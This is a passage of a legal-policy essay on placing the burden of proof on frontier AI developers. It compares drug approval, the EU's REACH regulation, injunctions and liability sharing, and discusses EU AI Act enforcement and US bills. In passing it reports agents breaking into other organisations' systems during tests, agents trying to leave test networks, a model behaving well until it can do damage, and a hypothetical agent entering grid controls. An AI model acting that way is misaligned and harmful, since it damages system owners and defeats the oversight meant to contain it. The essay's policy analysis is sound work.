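Paragraph 1 sets out the trigger, paragraph 2 the presumed facts, and paragraph 3 the rebuttal and its standard. If the evidence on the safeguard is evenly balanced, the power company wins. If a state enacts the clause, a federal court hearing a claim under that state's law should give it the same effect, because Federal Rule of Evidence 302 leaves the effect of such presumptions to state law.

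The phrase "ran on the developer's model" is the weakest part. Under this wording, the power company has no remedy if its logs lead only to a rented server, and it is unclear whether a model still counts as the developer's after someone else has downloaded and retrained it. Another paragraph could follow the Niigata mercury judgment and require the developer to prove that its model was not responsible once the claimant had traced the commands to the developer's servers.

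The phrase "without the owner's permission" will also cause arguments. Suppose the deployer supplies parts to the power company and has a password for its ordering system. The agent logs in with that password, then finds a way through to the grid controls. The developer would say the agent had permission to enter. American courts disagreed for years about similar words in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, until the Supreme Court read them narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The clause should therefore mention parts of a system that the agent had no permission to use.

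Under paragraph 5, a developer could make a small change to a safeguard, call it new and leave out the old version's failures. The duty to let an expert repeat the tests is also severe for a developer that no longer has the old model version, because it could then rely on none of its tests. That gives developers a strong reason to keep old versions, but a court may want an exception where no reasonable precaution would have prevented the loss of a version.

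"Reasonable care" remains vague, and two judges could disagree about how many tests it requires. The clause also excludes the factory that lost a day's sales in the blackout, because none of its property was damaged. If an agent entered the grid controls and left without changing anything, the power company could not use the clause.

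## Placing the burden before release or before harm

The clause for the break-in helps the power company because a developer can pay for $200 million of burnt transformers. Suppose the agent instead brings down power grids across a continent and does $1 trillion of damage. If the developer is worth $10 billion and loses every claim, the victims recover 1 per cent of their losses. Before the attack, the developer therefore has the same financial reason to take care as if the damage would be only $10 billion.

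Suppose the chance of such an attack is one in 1,000 a year. The public then faces an expected loss of $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay at most $10 million. A safeguard that halved the chance would be worth $500 million a year to the public but at most $5 million to the developer, so the developer would refuse to spend $50 million on it. Better rules of proof would barely change this, because even a presumption that raised the developer's chance of losing in court from 10 to 90 per cent would raise its expected payment only from $1 million to $9 million a year.

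The largest developers are worth far more than $10 billion, but a company that caused a catastrophe would probably lose much of its value as the claims arrived. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which no company could pay. It also cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5 per cent. Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, so the threat of damages can't directly deter developers from causing one. A law that aims to prevent such harms has to make the developer prove something before they happen.

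### Drug approval

American drug law puts the burden of proof on the company before it sells a drug. Under a 1938 statute, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling if the FDA did not object in time. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, a company has had to prove that a drug is both safe and effective, and it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the company can't sell the drug, though it would usually win a damages claim on the same evidence.

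In drug and vaccine approval, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks. Rare harms are often discovered only after approval, as with the first rotavirus vaccine. Approval would therefore be a weaker safeguard against an AI model whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

A company must also send the FDA its plans before it gives an experimental drug to people, and the FDA has 30 days to stop the trial. An AI law would need a similar check before testing, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and a check only before release could have missed the danger.

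### No data, no market

The European Union's main chemicals law, the REACH regulation of 2006, requires less. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply data on its hazards, with more data required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Under Article 5, titled "No data, no market", a company that doesn't do this can't sell the substance. The European Chemicals Agency checks that the file is complete but doesn't certify that the substance is safe, and the company can usually start making or importing it after three weeks.

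This is a burden of production. REACH shifts the burden of persuasion only for listed substances of very high concern. To keep using one, a company generally has to show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

A legislature could use the same two levels for AI. Every frontier developer would have to file the results of prescribed tests before release, including tests of whether its agents try to leave a test network. Only a developer whose agents had tried to leave would have to persuade the regulator that it had fixed the problem. The filing rule would also remove the advantage of not testing. Wendy Wagner wanted to remove that advantage in chemical cases by shifting the burden of proof on causation. But a file can be complete and still be inadequate. In 2018 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported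 that about a third of the registrations it had examined for high-volume chemicals fell short of the legal requirements.

### Injunctions against a future harm

Where no approval system exists, someone who fears a future harm can ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop the dangerous activity. The power company might do so if it learned that the same model version had attacked three other grids. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a claimant seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. A 10 per cent chance of a continental blackout might fail this test, even though the expected harm would be enormous.

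State courts can stop a dangerous activity before it injures anyone. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a hazardous waste site in Wilsonville because the evidence showed that serious harm was highly probable. Justice Ryan, concurring, suggested that courts should accept a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe. A legislature could adopt this suggestion and add a presumption. Once a claimant had proved that a model version had broken into systems similar to the claimant's, the developer would have to show that it had fixed the weakness in that version before continuing to run it.

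### Three cases on uncertain danger

*Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975) concerned a company that dumped 67,000 tons of mining waste a day into Lake Superior. Fibres in the waste resembling asbestos reached the drinking water of Duluth, Minnesota. Breathing asbestos causes cancer, but nobody knew whether drinking it did, and a study of tissue from dead Duluth residents had found no fibres. The trial judge closed the plant. The federal appeal court let it reopen within days. It later held that the waste raised a "reasonable medical concern", which was enough under a statute about pollution "endangering" health, even though nobody could say harm was more likely than not. But the court gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste to land, because closure would have put about 3,000 people out of work.

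An AI agency relying on this decision would need to identify a plausible route to harm and have evidence that somebody was exposed, such as records of agents reaching grid networks. It would also have to match the remedy to the uncertainty, for example by setting a deadline for disconnecting test environments from the internet instead of banning the tests.

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), another appeal court upheld limits on lead in petrol by five votes to four. People also absorb lead from food, paint and water, so the Environmental Protection Agency could not prove that exhaust fumes alone had poisoned anyone. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that danger depends on probability and severity, and that "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can justify action. The court allowed the agency to rely on suspected connections as long as it explained its reasoning.

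This is the most useful of the three decisions for catastrophic AI risk, because an agency could combine test results, small incidents and expert judgement into one finding. It is also the easiest to abuse, because an official can imagine a tiny chance of disaster from almost any new technology. The agency should therefore have to describe the steps that would lead to the disaster and the evidence for each.

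The Supreme Court was stricter in the *Benzene* decision (1980), which struck down a new limit on benzene in workplace air. Benzene causes leukaemia, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1. Its policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, said the agency first had to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". He added that this did not require exact figures. A one-in-a-billion chance of death was plainly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider one in 1,000 significant. The agency adopted the same limit in 1987, nine years after its first attempt, this time with a quantitative assessment.

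Under a similarly worded AI statute, an agency could not presume that every frontier model was dangerous until its developer proved otherwise. It would first have to estimate the risk, which is very hard for an event that has never happened. But the Court was interpreting one statute, and Congress can put the burden on the company, as it did for drugs. Congress should do so explicitly, because courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024).

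### Punitive damages for risks that did not materialise

Damages can still address part of the problem if a small accident comes first. Gabriel Weil's 2024 article, which argues for strict liability, also proposes punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm that its developer can pay for but that reveals the risk of a catastrophe it could not. The developer would pay for that risk through the smaller cases, before any catastrophe occurred.

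Suppose that each year a developer's agents have a 2 per cent chance of causing a $200 million break-in and a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 million a year. To charge the developer that amount through break-ins alone, a court would have to add $500 million to each judgment ($10 million divided by 0.02). A company worth $10 billion could pay this, so it would have a reason to reduce both risks.

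If the power company proved that an agent had reached the controls of critical infrastructure, a presumption could require the court to accept that the same weakness could have led to a catastrophe. The developer could rebut this by showing, for example, that a separate limit would have stopped the agent from reaching a second grid.

No presumption can provide the probability of catastrophe, though, and two honest experts could easily differ on it by a factor of 100. The extra award should be $5 billion if the chance is one in 10,000, and $50 million if it is one in a million.

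Weil's proposal would also usually need legislation, because most American states allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar. The Supreme Court has said that punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, which probably rules out $5 billion in punitive damages on top of $200 million in compensation. It also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the case, and most of the people at risk from a catastrophe would be outside it. A civil penalty payable to the state might avoid some of these limits, but it would still fail if the catastrophe came before any smaller harm, perhaps because a model had behaved well until it had the means to do serious damage.

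### Sharing liability among developers

Friedman proposes instead that other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot. The proposal follows the American system of insurance guaranty associations, in which solvent insurers help cover the customers of one that fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula could estimate from its computing power and AI revenue.

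Kierans and colleagues describe a precedent from nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps American nuclear liability at the insurance available to the industry. Part of that money comes from other operators, who each owe a contribution after a serious accident. Kierans and colleagues point out that an accident could do more damage than the available compensation would cover.

Shared liability for AI would also leave a gap in compensation. If five developers could pay $10 billion each, the victims of the $1 trillion attack would recover 5 per cent of their losses instead of 1 per cent. Friedman also expects developers to monitor one another and share safety tools, because each could lose money through another's carelessness. These precautions could matter more than the extra compensation.

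The scheme works with any rule for deciding who is liable in the first place, including a presumption of carelessness. Computing power and revenue, like market share, measure a developer's size rather than how often its agents misbehave. To improve the formula, the law could also presume that every developer belongs in the highest risk class until it produces independently checked tests that justify a lower one.

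The obvious objection is that a careful developer could go bankrupt because of a careless competitor. A developer that thinks this is likely whatever it does also has less reason to take precautions. Developers would also find it difficult to monitor each other, because they guard their secrets and antitrust law limits their cooperation. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would exempt some sharing of AI security information from antitrust law, but a company claiming the exemption would have to prove it acted in good faith and only for that purpose.

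### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate them without waiting for someone to be harmed. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. Under Article 93, it can request safety measures or have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission calls informal compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps these powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

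Under the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can extend to source code, model weights, the hosting infrastructure and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder to prepare a model for their tests. The power company would need years of litigation to get comparable access.

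A developer that intentionally or negligently refuses to provide requested information faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. But Article 101 doesn't provide for an adverse inference. If a developer withholds its safety tests, the Commission can fine it for withholding them, but still has to establish any other breach. By contrast, a court applying the EU's product liability directive would have to presume that the product was defective.

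According to RGPD's copy of *Article 55*, a developer that complies with a European harmonised standard is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. A developer that follows neither such a standard nor an approved code of practice bears the burden of demonstrating that it complies in some other adequate way.

The Commission can also act before its case is complete. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market on a "prima facie" finding, meaning that the evidence would establish a breach if nobody answered it. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to reply to its preliminary findings. This division of the burden suits catastrophic risk well, because a temporary order requires weaker evidence than a final penalty.

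### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first use of these powers concerns the break-ins of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments that the models can't break out of.

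On 6 December, Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act applies before a model is released. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers tests on models before release. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. If the lawyers' reading prevails, the Commission will have to wait until release to act on dangers that appeared in the laboratory.

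The Commission also needs people who can understand what it receives. Before its powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to the headline of a report by Pisonero Hernández.

### Who carries the burden in the federal drafts

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released on 4 June with Lori Trahan, who later drafted the CLAIM Act. It would require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire a licensed verifier to audit them twice a year. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes civil penalties that the US attorney general or, sometimes, state attorneys general could seek. It mentions no reversal of the burden of proof, so the government would presumably still have to prove a breach. The draft would also,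 for three years, override state laws on developing AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would let a cabinet secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but it expressly puts the burden of justifying the order on the secretary if the developer asks for an expedited hearing. The Office of Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) adds that each violation could cost up to $10 million a day. Because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending",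 the secretary might struggle to justify an order against a model that was dangerous but had not yet done anything alarming.

The verifier's review comes closest to placing a burden on developers. King explains in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's framework was adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore have to convince an outsider that its procedures were adequate, but not that a particular model was safe.

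Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would go further by requiring developers above a computing threshold to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying a model, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This is closer to "no data, no market" than to drug approval, because developers would have to take part in the programme but would not have to prove the model safe.

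### What a burden before release costs

A regulator will hold back some safe models and let some dangerous ones through, whoever bears the burden of proof. Putting the burden on the developer lets fewer dangerous models through but holds back more safe ones. In a hypothetical example, a regulator reviews 110 models, of which 100 are safe and 10 are dangerous. Delaying a safe model costs the public $500 million in lost benefits, and a dangerous one could do $1 trillion of harm.

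| | Developer must prove safety | Agency must prove danger |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models delayed | 20 | 5 |
| Cost of those delays | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Dangerous models stopped | 9 | 5 |
| Expected harm prevented if each has a 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe | $18 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected harm prevented if each has a 1 in 5,000 chance | $1.8 billion | $1 billion |

At a probability of one in 500, putting the burden on the developer has a slightly higher net benefit, $8 billion against $7.5 billion. At one in 5,000, both rules cost more than they save, and putting the burden on the developer costs far more. The choice therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows. These figures also leave out extinction, which is hard to price.

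Experience with drugs suggests that delay can do considerable harm. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though new drugs also became scarcer in Britain over the same period. The FDA aims to decide an ordinary application in about ten months, by which time a frontier developer may have replaced the model under review. Delay can also reduce safety if it holds up a fix. American drug companies can strengthen a warning label before the FDA approves the change, and an AI law should similarly let developers tighten a safeguard immediately and justify it afterwards.

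The burden also favours large companies. A $50 million review would cost half a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $100 million a year, but 0.5 per cent for one that takes in $10 billion. The larger company will also have staff who know what the regulator accepts. A high computing threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the FRONTIER Act's text, spares most small developers, and the regulator could lend the others equipment and experts for the required tests. Exempting all small developers would be riskier, since a small company with a powerful model could do as much damage as a large one but pay for less of it.
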